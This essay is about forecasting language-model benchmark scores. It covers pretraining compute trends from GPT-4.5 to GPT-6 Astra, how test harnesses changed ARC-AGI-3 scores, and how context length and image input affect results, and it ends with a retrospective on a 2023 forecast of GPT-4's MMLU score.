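GPT-4.5 disappointed many users when OpenAI released it in February 2025. It had used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, but it seemed only slightly better than GPT-4o and did worse than o3-mini, a reasoning model that cost a fiftieth as much. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, and he thought OpenAI would have seen this as "a big disaster".

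The comparison with GPT-4o is weak evidence about pretraining, because OpenAI had been improving everything else since GPT-4. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow looked for models that differed in compute but were built with mostly the same methods. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months of 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. tmychow fitted a trend relating their benchmark scores to their pretraining compute, extended it to GPT-4.5's estimated 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and found that GPT-4.5 was "on track with, if not beating" the trend.

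As a check, tmychow started instead from GPT-4's own scores and added the improvement that the Llama trend implied for the increase in effective compute. That increase is 160-fold, because compute rises tenfold and efficiency rises fourfold a year for two years. The two methods gave very similar results.

The test has weaknesses. Meta used its larger models to help train the two smallest ones, which would make the small models perform better than their compute would suggest and flatten the trend. It also trained its small models on far more tokens per parameter than was efficient, which would steepen the trend. One reader pointed out that developers have become better at post-training and may use it to raise benchmark scores, so nobody can be sure what pretraining contributed without access to the models from before post-training.

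The capability scale from the *Rosetta Stone* study provides a second check. On it, Ho and colleagues gave OpenAI's models these values, with the reasoning models at high effort:

| Model | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 |
| o1 | 2.28 |
| o3 | 2.51 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 |

At the average k of 0.168, ten times the compute should add 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39. GPT-4.5 scored 0.49 above GPT-4, so the extra pretraining seems to have helped at least as much as it did for Llama. But the same study's yearly gain from methods would have added another 0.6 over two years, and GPT-4.5 fell far short of that. Every model that set a record on this scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5 was not. A forecaster who applied the general efficiency trend to GPT-4.5 would have predicted about 2.6, almost the level that GPT-5 reached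 six months later.

OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-5's training compute, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that it was very likely lower than GPT-4.5's. Before reasoning models, developers typically spent about a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. The new post-training techniques used for reasoning models let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training could match one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older post-training.

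That explains why OpenAI could use less compute for GPT-5, but a larger model with the same post-training should have been even better. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time to make one. Reasoning training on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have needed more experiments and more problems to train on, and competitors were already ahead in coding. The forecaster Peter Wildeford also thought GPT-5 had a smaller base model than GPT-4.5, because it answered so quickly.

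The claim covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. It also notes that a developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, which makes it unclear which model's compute to count.

GPT-5 broke a pattern that forecasters had relied on. Each whole-numbered GPT had used about a hundred times the compute of the one before, and Wildeford's *GPT-5* describes an implied tenfold increase in effective compute for each half-number step. GPT-5 would therefore have had ten times GPT-4.5's compute, which Transformer puts at 10²⁷ FLOP. By You's estimate, OpenAI would have had to dedicate at least 200,000 of its roughly 500,000 chips to the training run for months. A forecaster who compared the compute implied by the version number with the available hardware could have seen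 before the release that a tenfold increase was unlikely.

The mistaken assumption that GPT-5 used ten times GPT-4.5's compute would have produced a fairly good forecast, a capability score of 2.48 against the actual 2.65. A forecaster who knew that compute had fallen, and trusted the curve, would have predicted less than 2.09. Compute would have had to increase 28-fold to explain the rise from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 by itself.

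One forecast of GPT-5's capabilities did well without using compute. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures how long a software task can take a human before a model's success rate falls to 50%. Wildeford extended the past trend in this measure to predict 2 hours 54 minutes for GPT-5, with a 90% interval of 1.4 to 4.4 hours, and METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. Extending the trend works when the model is likely to be among the best at its release, as GPT-5 was, but it would have misled anyone forecasting GPT-4.5.

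### One model, two scores

The remaining correction is for test conditions. A harness is the software that gives a model its task and tools and controls what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by ARC Prize, consists of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by playing. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported best scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model with two different harnesses.

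The Standard harness treats every company's model alike and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses a long history into a summary. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort and published the cost of each run:

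| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (nearest $100) | Adapter cost (nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

Reasoning effort made a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the other. Judging by cost, it was also a poor guide to total inference compute. In both harnesses, the run with no reasoning effort cost more than the run with maximum effort, presumably because a model that hasn't understood a game takes more turns.

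OpenAI had already described the effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When the model could keep its reasoning and summarize its history, it scored 38.3% with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in tests that use its own settings, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the technical point.

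Translating this gain into effective compute gives absurd answers. On the illustrative S-curve, moving from 62.7% to 99.9% would take about 40,000 times the compute. Added points work better, though still not well. The two settings multiplied Sol's odds of success by about 4. Applying the same multiplier to Astra's 62.7% predicts 87%, which is 13 points too low. (The Sol comparison used the public games and the Astra scores come from a semi-private set, so they aren't strictly comparable.)

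Differences between harnesses also distorted the reported progress between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that many outlets, including TNW itself, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. A better harness can also help other companies' models. TNW reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

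Not every harness helps this much. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), the small model GPT-5.4-mini gained 17 points on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs when it wrote its own harness, and more when stronger models wrote one for it. In *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026), coding agents given a scratchpad and a tool for tracking hypotheses mostly used the scratchpad to repeat reasoning they would have produced anyway, and rarely tracked more than one hypothesis. The ARC-AGI-3 settings probably helped more because they restored memory that the model had lost, while the scratchpad gave the agents nothing they lacked.

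A forecast of a benchmark score should therefore specify the harness, the effort setting and, preferably, a cost limit. It should also specify which page will be used to check the score, because published figures can change. TNW, citing *Fortune*, reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its Astra announcement after publishing it. One of them, a hallucination rate, went from 4.2% to 2% and back.

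### Whether pretraining scale still pays

GPT-5 is the best-known example supporting the view that public scale figures no longer predict much, but other models support it too. According to tmychow, GPT-4o and its mid-2024 rival from Anthropic were 4 to 8 times smaller than GPT-4 and performed at least comparably. Transformer reported that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller competitors. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash beat the much larger V4-Pro on the company's own tests.

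These cases show that differences in method can outweigh differences in scale, not that increasing scale no longer helps. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI. On the *Rosetta Stone* scale, tripling compute raises a model's score by 0.18. One of these models, o3, scored 0.91 above GPT-4, so compute can account for at most a fifth of that improvement. If leading developers all use similar amounts of compute, compute can't explain much of the difference between their models, even if it has a strong effect.

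GPT-4.5 is better evidence because its compute changed a lot, and both checks suggest a normal return. There are also economic reasons to expect larger runs again. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase reasoning training compute tenfold every four months. If reasoning training started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months, and each further increase would then be as expensive as scaling the whole run. tmychow adds that long reasoning makes every answer costly, so at some point a larger model that needs fewer tokens becomes cheaper to serve.

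On this reasoning, Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. A year later, nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the prediction was right. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. Astra costs two and a half times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, which could reflect a larger model or a higher profit margin.

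Even with a published compute figure, a wide range of scores would have been possible. Astra gained 55 points over Sol on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Sol scored 162, a gap of about three months of progress at the recent rate. TNW reported that the two models tied at launch on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored below Astra on Epoch AI's general index but above it in software engineering, 167 to 164.

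Reports on spending don't settle the question either. Epoch AI's *Publications* page lists a November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, but those rates are for each company's total compute spending. Josh You had told Transformer that he didn't expect a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.

For now, forecasters can reasonably trust scale figures most when comparing models from one developer with similar methods and post-training. For a new generation, it is safer to start from the predecessor's score under the same test conditions, add the improvement expected at the recent rate, and adjust moderately for any announced change in compute. DeepSeek may soon provide a cleaner test of how compute relates to scores than any closed model of 2026. If it publishes the active parameters and training tokens of its 2-trillion-parameter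 model, as it did for V4-Pro, outsiders can calculate the compute of both models and compare the change in compute with the change in scores.

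## What context length and input types tell a forecaster

Developers that keep a model's size and compute secret usually still announce its context length and the inputs it accepts, because customers need to know both. Scaling laws don't include either one, but both can affect benchmark scores, by an amount that depends on what the benchmark contains. A longer context window lets a model attempt tasks that were too long for its predecessor, and image input lets it process figures that a text-only model cannot.

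### Announced, trained and usable length

Long inputs take a lot of computation because attention compares each token with all the tokens before it. Doubling the length of an input doubles the average number of comparisons per token and quadruples the total. In a model with GPT-3's dimensions, at the original limit of 2,048 tokens, attention adds only 1.4% to the computation that uses the model's weights. At about 147,000 tokens, attention would take as much computation as the weights, and at a million tokens it would take nearly seven times as much.

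Longer contexts also take more memory, because a model keeps intermediate results for every earlier token to avoid recalculating them. GPT-3 would need about 4.7 megabytes per token for this at 16-bit precision, so a million tokens would fill about 59 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Newer designs store much less. According to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, Meta said that its Llama 4 Scout model needs eight H100s to process 1.4 million tokens. Together those chips hold 640 gigabytes, so Scout can use at most about a tenth of GPT-3's memory per token.

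Developers do most of their training on short sequences because long ones take more compute per token. DeepSeek used sequences longer than about 4,000 tokens for less than 1% of V3's training tokens. Developers can also adjust how a model represents the position of each token, so that it accepts inputs longer than any it was trained on. The announced maximum can therefore differ from both the longest sequences used in training and the length up to which the model performs about as well as it does on short inputs. Announcements usually give only the maximum, although forecasters mostly need the last of these lengths.

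### What length alone does to a score

Long documents are usually harder than short ones in several ways, so lower scores on them don't show that length is the cause. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) changed only the length. They split short tasks, such as MMLU questions and GSM8K math problems, into the information needed and the question, then put up to 30,000 irrelevant tokens between the two.

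They separately tested whether the model could still find the information by asking it to recite the problem word for word. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model with an announced limit of 128,000 tokens, recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy in answering the same problems fell by 24.2%.

The first version of the test used essays as padding, which might have distracted the models. In a second version the team used blank spaces. In a third, possible only with open models, they blocked the model from attending to the padding at all, so that only the distance between the two parts changed. The scores with no padding and with 30,000 tokens of it were:

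| Task | Llama 3.1 8B (padding blocked) | Mistral 7B (padding blocked) | GPT-4o (spaces) | Gemini 2.0 (spaces) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 listed numbers | 97% → 47% | 66% → 32% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| GSM8K | 86% → 67% | 65% → 49% | 88% → 81% | 83% → 89% |
| MMLU | 63% → 42% | 54% → 42% | 82% → 81% | 82% → 78% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 57% → 7% | 35% → 27% | 68% → 65% | 86% → 84% |

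The small open models lost a lot, while GPT-4o and Gemini lost at most 7 points, and Gemini improved on one task. The team also tested Anthropic's Claude, but its published figures are identical for two different tasks, which looks like a copying error. Stronger models may handle long inputs better, but these models differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove it. All of them are at least a year old, so a forecaster shouldn't apply their losses directly to a 2026 model.

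On one set of questions from RULER, a harder benchmark in which the model has to find the answer among many documents, GPT-4o's score fell from 71.2% with 4,000 tokens of input to 63.2% with 128,000. A harness can recover some of the accuracy lost on long inputs. When Du and colleagues had Mistral 7B copy out the relevant text and then solve the problem from that copy alone, its GSM8K score at about 26,000 tokens rose from 35.5% to 66.7%.

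### Llama 4 Scout's 10 million tokens

Meta released Scout in April 2025 with an announced context length of 10 million tokens. Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, called this length an industry first but described it as "claimed". Meta had trained Scout on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens, about one-fortieth of the announced length.

Scout did poorly in independent testing at lengths far below either figure. Fiction.liveBench tests how well models understand stories, and Epoch AI describes it as harder than tests that only require finding a planted sentence. It can ask the same questions at different lengths because each shortened version of a story keeps the details that matter. At 120,000 tokens, Scout scored 15.6%, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. Llama 4 Maverick, which has the same number of active parameters but more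 in total, scored 28.1%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%.

The benchmark has 32 questions, and these three percentages correspond to 5, 9 and 29 correct answers. Scout and Maverick differ by only four questions, which could be luck, but the gap between either of them and Gemini is much too large to be luck.

Meta's own figures also give little sign that Scout benefited from its longer window. One test, MTOB, has a model translate between English and Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, using a book about the language that is included in the prompt. Meta's *Llama 4* page lists these scores:

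| Model | Announced context length | Half the book (into / from Kalamang) | Whole book (into / from Kalamang) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 10 million | 42.2 / 36.6 | 39.7 / 36.3 |
| Maverick | 1 million | 54.0 / 46.4 | 50.8 / 46.7 |

Maverick scored higher throughout, although its announced context length was a tenth of the other model's. Giving the models the second half of the book brought almost no gain in one direction and lowered the scores in the other. A forecaster could have ranked the two models correctly on long documents by their general ability, but not by their announced context lengths.

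### Benchmarks that a longer window can change

A longer window matters most for tasks that didn't fit into the old one. These can include questions about whole books or large collections of documents, and software tasks, since a codebase of 100,000 lines takes up about a million tokens if a line averages ten. Agents, which work through a task in many steps, can fill a window even when each step is short. An agent that reads or writes 2,000 tokens at each of 200 steps ends with a history of 400,000 tokens.

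Even for these tasks, a longer window isn't always necessary. A coding agent can search a codebase and open only the files it needs. A harness can also summarize an agent's history as it grows, as OpenAI's did for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. If the predecessor already had a harness like this, a longer window will probably add less than a forecaster would expect from the announcement.

A longer context window barely helps a model answer short questions. GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens was usually enough for an MMLU question and five worked examples. A longer window does help a reasoning model whose reasoning would not fit in a shorter one, because reasoning tokens also take up space. This was a constraint with windows of 8,000 tokens, but it should rarely affect short questions with windows of several hundred thousand.

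### New benchmarks for models that can see

A model that accepts images can take tests that its text-only predecessor could not, so a forecaster has no earlier scores from the same developer to extrapolate from. The best substitute is probably the scores of other developers' models that accept images and perform similarly on text.

Text scores are a better guide to some image tests than to others. In Meta's results, Maverick beat Scout by 6.2 points on MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark, and by 4.0 points on MMMU, which asks college-level questions about images. But it led by only 1.2 points on ChartQA, which tests chart reading, and the two models tied at 94.4 on DocVQA, which uses scanned documents. Two models from one family aren't much evidence, but it makes sense that general ability would matter more on tests that require reasoning about an image than on those that mostly require reading it.

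A strong language model can also have surprising gaps in its vision. *An Early Evaluation of GPT-4V(ision)* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that OpenAI's first widely available model with image input did impressively on English visual benchmarks but couldn't read simple Chinese text in images. A forecast for a developer's first model with image input should therefore allow for a wide range of performance.

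### Exam questions with figures

The second effect is on exams that are mostly text but include some figures. OpenAI published GPT-4's scores on 34 exams and coding tests both with and without vision. Vision left 25 of them unchanged, raised seven and lowered two:

| Exam | Without vision | With vision |
|---|---|---|
| GRE Quantitative (130–170) | 157 | 163 |
| GRE Verbal (130–170) | 165 | 169 |
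| LSAT | 161 | 163 |
| SAT Math (out of 800) | 690 | 700 |
| AP Microeconomics (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |
| AP US History (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |
| AMC 12, competition math (out of 150) | 48 | 60 |
| AMC 10, competition math (out of 150) | 36 | 30 |
| USNCO, chemistry (out of 60) | 38 | 36 |

Some of these differences are probably noise. A correct answer on the AMC tests is worth 6 points, so GPT-4 got two more questions right on the AMC 12 with vision and one fewer on the AMC 10. Because of code errors it noticed afterward, OpenAI also extracted the answers differently in some runs without vision, including those for the GRE and SAT Math, though it thought this had little effect. Still, the 4-point gain on a verbal exam makes it harder to attribute the full 6-point gain on the quantitative one to vision.

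The comparison also understates how much vision can help. For written answers, OpenAI described every figure in words and used the same score for both versions, and several of the multiple-choice sections had no figures. Vision could make a difference only in the remaining multiple-choice sections, where the version without vision got a meaningless filename in place of each figure.

Models can often answer questions about a figure without seeing it. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested a text-only GPT-4 on a sample US medical licensing exam in which 49 of 376 questions referred to an image or graph. With five worked examples, it answered 79.6% of those 49 correctly by using the rest of the question and ruling out unlikely options, compared with 87.8% of the other questions. If seeing the images had raised its accuracy on the 49 questions to 87.8%, its overall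 score would have risen by only about 1 percentage point.

The gain was larger in the mathematics section of Brazil's university admission exam, where 43% of the questions required understanding an image. *Evaluating GPT-4's Vision Capabilities on Brazilian University Admission Exams* (2023) reports that GPT-4 Turbo with Vision scored 54.5% on both the 2022 and 2023 exams without the images, and 61.4% and 65.9% with them. If the whole gain came from questions with images, accuracy on those questions rose by about 16 points in 2022 and 26 in 2023. Replacing the images with written captions left the 2022 score at 61.4% but raised the 2023 score to 75.0%, so the model was apparently misreading some of the images.

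### Whether images help or hurt text ability

The third effect is the hardest to predict. Training on images might teach a model things that text doesn't, or it might use up compute and parameters that would have improved its text ability. *NaViL* (2025) summarizes an earlier scaling law for text, images and speech that includes a separate term for this synergy or competition. In 2023, Wu, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4V did worse on language tests than the text version of GPT-4. But they used only 656 test cases, and OpenAI may have changed other things between the two versions.

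Recent studies provide much better evidence by training otherwise similar models from scratch. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, trained models with 71 million to 3 billion active parameters on 250 billion tokens of text, and added as many as 75 billion tokens of images and their accompanying text. When the amount of ordinary text was fixed, the average score on 16 text benchmarks was about the same with or without images.

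When total compute is fixed, though, images take some of it away from text. The team estimated how much more compute a model trained partly on images needs to reach the same text loss as a text-only one:

| Multimodal tokens per text token | Extra compute needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.7% |
| 0.2 | 9.8% |
| 0.3 | 16.9% |

Even the largest of these corrections is small. On the illustrative S-curve from earlier sections, the equivalent of losing 17% of the compute lowers a score of 50% to about 48%. But the 17% estimate comes from training runs of at most about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and nobody outside the large developers knows whether the same percentages hold at a thousand times that scale.

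In October much of the same team tested whether the images themselves matter, or only the text that comes with them (*More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They trained pairs of models on identical data, except that blank padding replaced every image for one model in each pair. Loss on ordinary text differed by at most about 0.13%, and the average score on 15 text benchmarks hardly changed. The largest model trained with real images did better on some text-only spatial tasks, such as navigation and tracking where objects are. If a model was trained on images, a forecaster could reasonably predict slightly higher scores on benchmarks of that kind, but not on other text benchmarks.

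The type of visual data can also affect how well a model predicts text. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and New York University, compared a model trained on 520 billion text tokens with models trained on that much text plus 520 billion multimodal tokens. Models given video without captions predicted ordinary web text as well as the text-only model or slightly better, while those given images with captions did slightly worse. The team suspects the captions rather than the images, because captions read differently from ordinary web text. All the models with visual data did slightly worse than the text-only model on a second, less familiar collection of text.

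Image generation seems to matter even less for text. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) compared trillion-token training runs with different data mixtures and found that training on language improved both image understanding and image generation, but learning to generate images did little to improve language performance. An announcement that a model can generate images is therefore no reason to change a forecast of its text scores.

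### Counting image and video tokens

If a developer trains on images or video, its stated token count may include them, and how many tokens they add depends on technical choices. Wu, Wu and colleagues allowed up to 1,536 tokens per image, but only 512 in tests whose prompts included worked examples. Tong and colleagues took one frame per second from their videos and shrank it to 224 × 224 pixels. One version of their model cut each frame into squares of 14 × 14 pixels, which gives 256 tokens per frame and about 920,000 for an hour of video. At 24 frames per second, the same hour would be 22 million tokens. A transcript of an hour of speech might be 12,000.

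A forecaster needs different parts of the token count for different steps. Suppose a developer announces 30 trillion training tokens, half of which are images and video. The compute estimate should include all 30 trillion, because the model processes them all, but a scaling law for text loss should include only the 15 trillion text tokens. Using 15 trillion instead of 30 trillion raises the data penalty in the replicated Chinchilla formula from 0.025 to 0.032 nats. At the crude rate of 3 MMLU points per 0.01 nats, treating all the tokens as text would make the forecast about 2 points too high.

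The best mix of text and visual data may also change with scale. Tong and colleagues estimated that in models without a mixture of experts, the ideal amount of visual data grows faster than the ideal amount of text. By their fit, the ideal ratio of visual data to text would be 14 times as high for a model with 100 billion parameters as for one with 1 billion. Using a mixture of experts narrowed the difference in growth. The visual share of a developer's previous training set may therefore be a poor guide to the share in a much larger one.

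### Adjusting a forecast

Before changing anything, a forecaster should check whether the feature is new. Most leading models already accept images, so "multimodal" often describes something the predecessor could do too, and its scores then already include the benefit. If the feature is new, the adjustment for most benchmarks is

change in score = share of questions affected × change in accuracy on those questions

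Suppose that 20% of a benchmark's tasks were too long for the predecessor's context window and counted as failures, and that it solved 60% of the rest, for a score of 48%. If the new model has a long enough window and solves 60% of the long tasks too, the longer window adds 12 points. If it is only half as good at the long tasks, the window adds 6. The lower figure is the safer guess unless the developer has published results at that length.

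The Brazilian exams suggest that image input adds roughly 16 to 26 points on questions that need a figure, or 3 to 5 points overall if those questions make up a fifth of the exam. The gain should be smaller if the text and answer options reveal much of the answer, as in the medical exam.

| Benchmark | If only "longer context" is announced | If only "multimodal" is announced |
|---|---|---|
| Short text questions, such as MMLU | no change | no change, but extend the range down by about 2 points |
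| Exams with some figures | no change | apply the formula to the questions with figures |
| Long documents and stories | apply the formula to tasks that didn't fit before | no change |
| Large codebases and long agent tasks | apply the formula, but add less if the old harness searched or summarized | no change, unless the tasks involve screenshots or diagrams |
| Spatial problems described in words | no change | add a point or two at most |
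| Questions about images | no change | use the scores of rival models with similar text ability |
| Questions about long videos | add something only if the predecessor accepted video but had to skip much of it | use rivals' scores, if "multimodal" includes video at all |

The 2 points in the first row allow for compute spent on images instead of text. *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions* describes a forecast that GPT-4 would be text-only with a window of 8,000 tokens. Being wrong about images would barely affect such a forecast's accuracy on MMLU, which doesn't contain any.

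## The 2023 forecast of GPT-4 and how to score such forecasts

In February 2023, about a month before OpenAI released GPT-4, Stephen McAleese published a forecast of the model that started with chips and ended with a benchmark score. He gave his inputs at each step and later wrote a retrospective, so outsiders can trace his 7.5-point error on MMLU to particular steps.

### From chips to 78.9%

OpenAI hadn't announced GPT-4's training compute, so McAleese estimated it from hardware. He assumed OpenAI had run Nvidia A100 chips at 160 trillion operations per second each, about half their peak speed. In 2020, Microsoft had announced a supercomputer with 10,000 chips for OpenAI, and McAleese allowed for 2,000 to 15,000 chips running for one to six months. He entered these ranges in Squiggle, a programming language for calculating with uncertain quantities, which treats each range as a 90% interval.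 The median result was 5.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 18 times GPT-3's training compute, with a 50% chance of a value between 3.2 and 9.7 × 10²⁴.

In its tables, DeepMind recommended roughly 175 to 280 billion parameters for that budget. Altman had said that GPT-4 wouldn't be much larger than GPT-3, so McAleese assumed 175 billion parameters, the same as GPT-3, and 4 trillion training tokens. The Chinchilla formula, with its published constants, gave a loss of 1.873 for GPT-4, compared with 2.002 for GPT-3.

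He then used the same formula to calculate the losses of five earlier models and fitted a straight line to their MMLU scores:

| Model | Calculated loss | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2.134 | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 | 2.002 | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 1.993 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 1.934 | 67.6% |
| PaLM | 1.924 | 69.3% |

GPT-J, a small open model with 6 billion parameters, scored barely above chance. The line's slope is about −203 points per nat, so lowering the loss by 0.01 raises the predicted score by about two points. At a loss of 1.873, the predicted score is 78.9%, which would have beaten the record at the time, 75.2% by a fine-tuned version of PaLM. McAleese told a reader that his predictions were probably somewhat conservative because he had left out nearly all algorithmic improvements.

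### How the forecast turned out

OpenAI reported 86.4%. It withheld GPT-4's training compute, parameter count and token count, so those three outcomes come from an estimate or from the leak:

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 78.9% | 86.4% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5.63 × 10²⁴ | about 2.2 × 10²⁵ (Epoch AI's estimate) |
| Parameters | 175 billion | 280 billion active, 1.8 trillion total (leak) |
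| Training tokens | 4 trillion | 13 trillion (leak) |
| Context length | 8,192 tokens | 8,192 and 32,768 tokens |
| Input | text | text and images |
| Release | around the middle of 2023 | 14 March 2023 |

In his retrospective, McAleese gave his MMLU prediction as 79.4% instead of 78.9%, without explaining the difference. He called his prediction of the context length partly correct. According to the leak, OpenAI pretrained GPT-4 with a context of about 8,000 tokens and made the longer version by fine-tuning, so he was right about the pretrained model. His reasoning was weaker than the result, because he had doubled ChatGPT's 4,096 tokens when, as a reader pointed out, another GPT-3.5 model already accepted about 8,000.

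McAleese based his prediction that GPT-4 would be text-only on Altman's remarks in 2021. Another reader objected that these remarks were very old and that recent reports all pointed to image or video input. McAleese later called the text-only prediction his most obviously incorrect one. He had also predicted that people would be unable to tell GPT-4's writing from a human's. He thought this had come true, but he relied on his own impression because he knew of no measurement.

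His claim to have predicted GPT-4's loss fairly accurately is hard to accept. He inferred an actual loss of 1.85 from GPT-4's MMLU score, using the same five models, so the loss figure isn't independent evidence. He also read about 1.2 bits per word from OpenAI's chart of loss on its own code and converted this to 1.73 nats. A bit is 0.69 nats, so the correct figure is 0.83. Neither 1.73 nor 0.83 is comparable with a Chinchilla loss, because OpenAI measured loss on different text.

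### Where the error arose

The compute estimate was about a quarter of the leaked figure. According to the text that Thompson saved, OpenAI used about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, at 32% to 36% of their peak speed. Comparing each input with the middle of McAleese's range gives:

| | McAleese's median | Leak | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 5,500 | 25,000 | 4.6 |
| Training time | 73 days | 90 to 100 days | 1.3 |
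| Speed per chip (trillion operations per second) | 160 | 100 to 112 | 0.7 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.15 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 |

His main error was in the number of chips, and his overestimate of their speed partly offset it. Readers had warned him about the number before the release. One noted that OpenAI's cluster had grown since 2020 and that Morgan Stanley believed GPT-5 was already training on 25,000 chips, most of which OpenAI had also used for GPT-4. More than 15,000 chips therefore seemed entirely possible.

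McAleese's parameter and token figures also imply less compute than he forecast. Training a model with 175 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter less than his median estimate. To use the full budget, he would have needed about 5.4 trillion tokens, and the line would then have given 80.9%.

Refitting the line to McAleese's five points and replacing the inputs one at a time shows how much the wrong inputs affected the prediction. (These calculations are new and aren't from either of his posts.) With 13 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion, the prediction rises from 78.9% to 85.9%. Also changing the parameter count to the leaked active count of 280 billion raises it to 87.7%. So with the leaked inputs, the prediction is within 1.3 points of the true score, and most of the improvement comes from changing the token count.

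It would be easy to conclude that the line was sound and only the inputs were wrong. But other choices that a careful forecaster could have made give very different answers from the same five models:

| Method | McAleese's inputs | Leaked inputs, active parameters | Leaked inputs, total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, as published | 78.9% | 87.7% | 92.7% |
| Straight line without GPT-J | 82.9% | 93.8% | 99.9% |
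| Straight line with the replicated Chinchilla constants | 73.0% | 79.1% | 84.4% |
| S-curve from 25% to 100% | 86.3% | 93.2% | 95.5% |
| S-curve without GPT-J | 81.8% | 88.9% | 91.8% |

GPT-J strongly affects the fitted line because its loss is far from the others. There is a good case for leaving it out, since models that score barely above chance are a poor guide to how scores rise later, and McAleese noted afterward that MMLU scores improve slowly in small models and then faster. But leaving it out makes the line too steep for the leaked inputs. Switching to the more accurate Chinchilla constants makes the original forecast worse by almost 6 points. The S-curve comes within 0.1 points of the actual score using McAleese's wrong inputs, which must be luck.

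The straight line also rises above 100% when the loss falls below 1.77, and it predicts 116% at 1.69, the lowest loss the published formula allows. One near-hit at 86% doesn't validate the line, because a line that is wrong everywhere else can still pass close to one point.

The missing post-training correction could also explain most of the error. Fine-tuning had raised PaLM's score by 5.9 points, from 69.3% to 75.2%, and OpenAI was known to fine-tune its models. Adding 5.9 points to the original forecast gives 84.8%. Adding them to the 87.7% from the leaked inputs gives 93.6%, which is too high. Either the compute or the post-training could explain most of the error, so one result isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

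Random variation in the test can be ruled out. OpenAI says MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a score of 86.4% has a standard error of only about 0.3 points from the choice of questions.

McAleese thought he could have made the forecast in early 2021 without losing much accuracy. That seems unlikely, because only one of his five models, GPT-3, existed then, and DeepMind didn't publish the formula until 2022.

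### An 8% error or a 50% error

In the retrospective, McAleese compared his prediction of 79.4% with GPT-4's actual score of 86.4%, calculated a relative error of 8.1%, and called the prediction fairly accurate. A reader objected that GPT-4 got 13.6% of the questions wrong and McAleese had predicted about 20%, which was 50% more mistakes than the model made. McAleese answered that relative error was the standard measure, and that students who score 91% and 99% on a test both get an A. The reader replied that for an airline, the difference between 99% and 99.99999% of flights landing safely is enormous.

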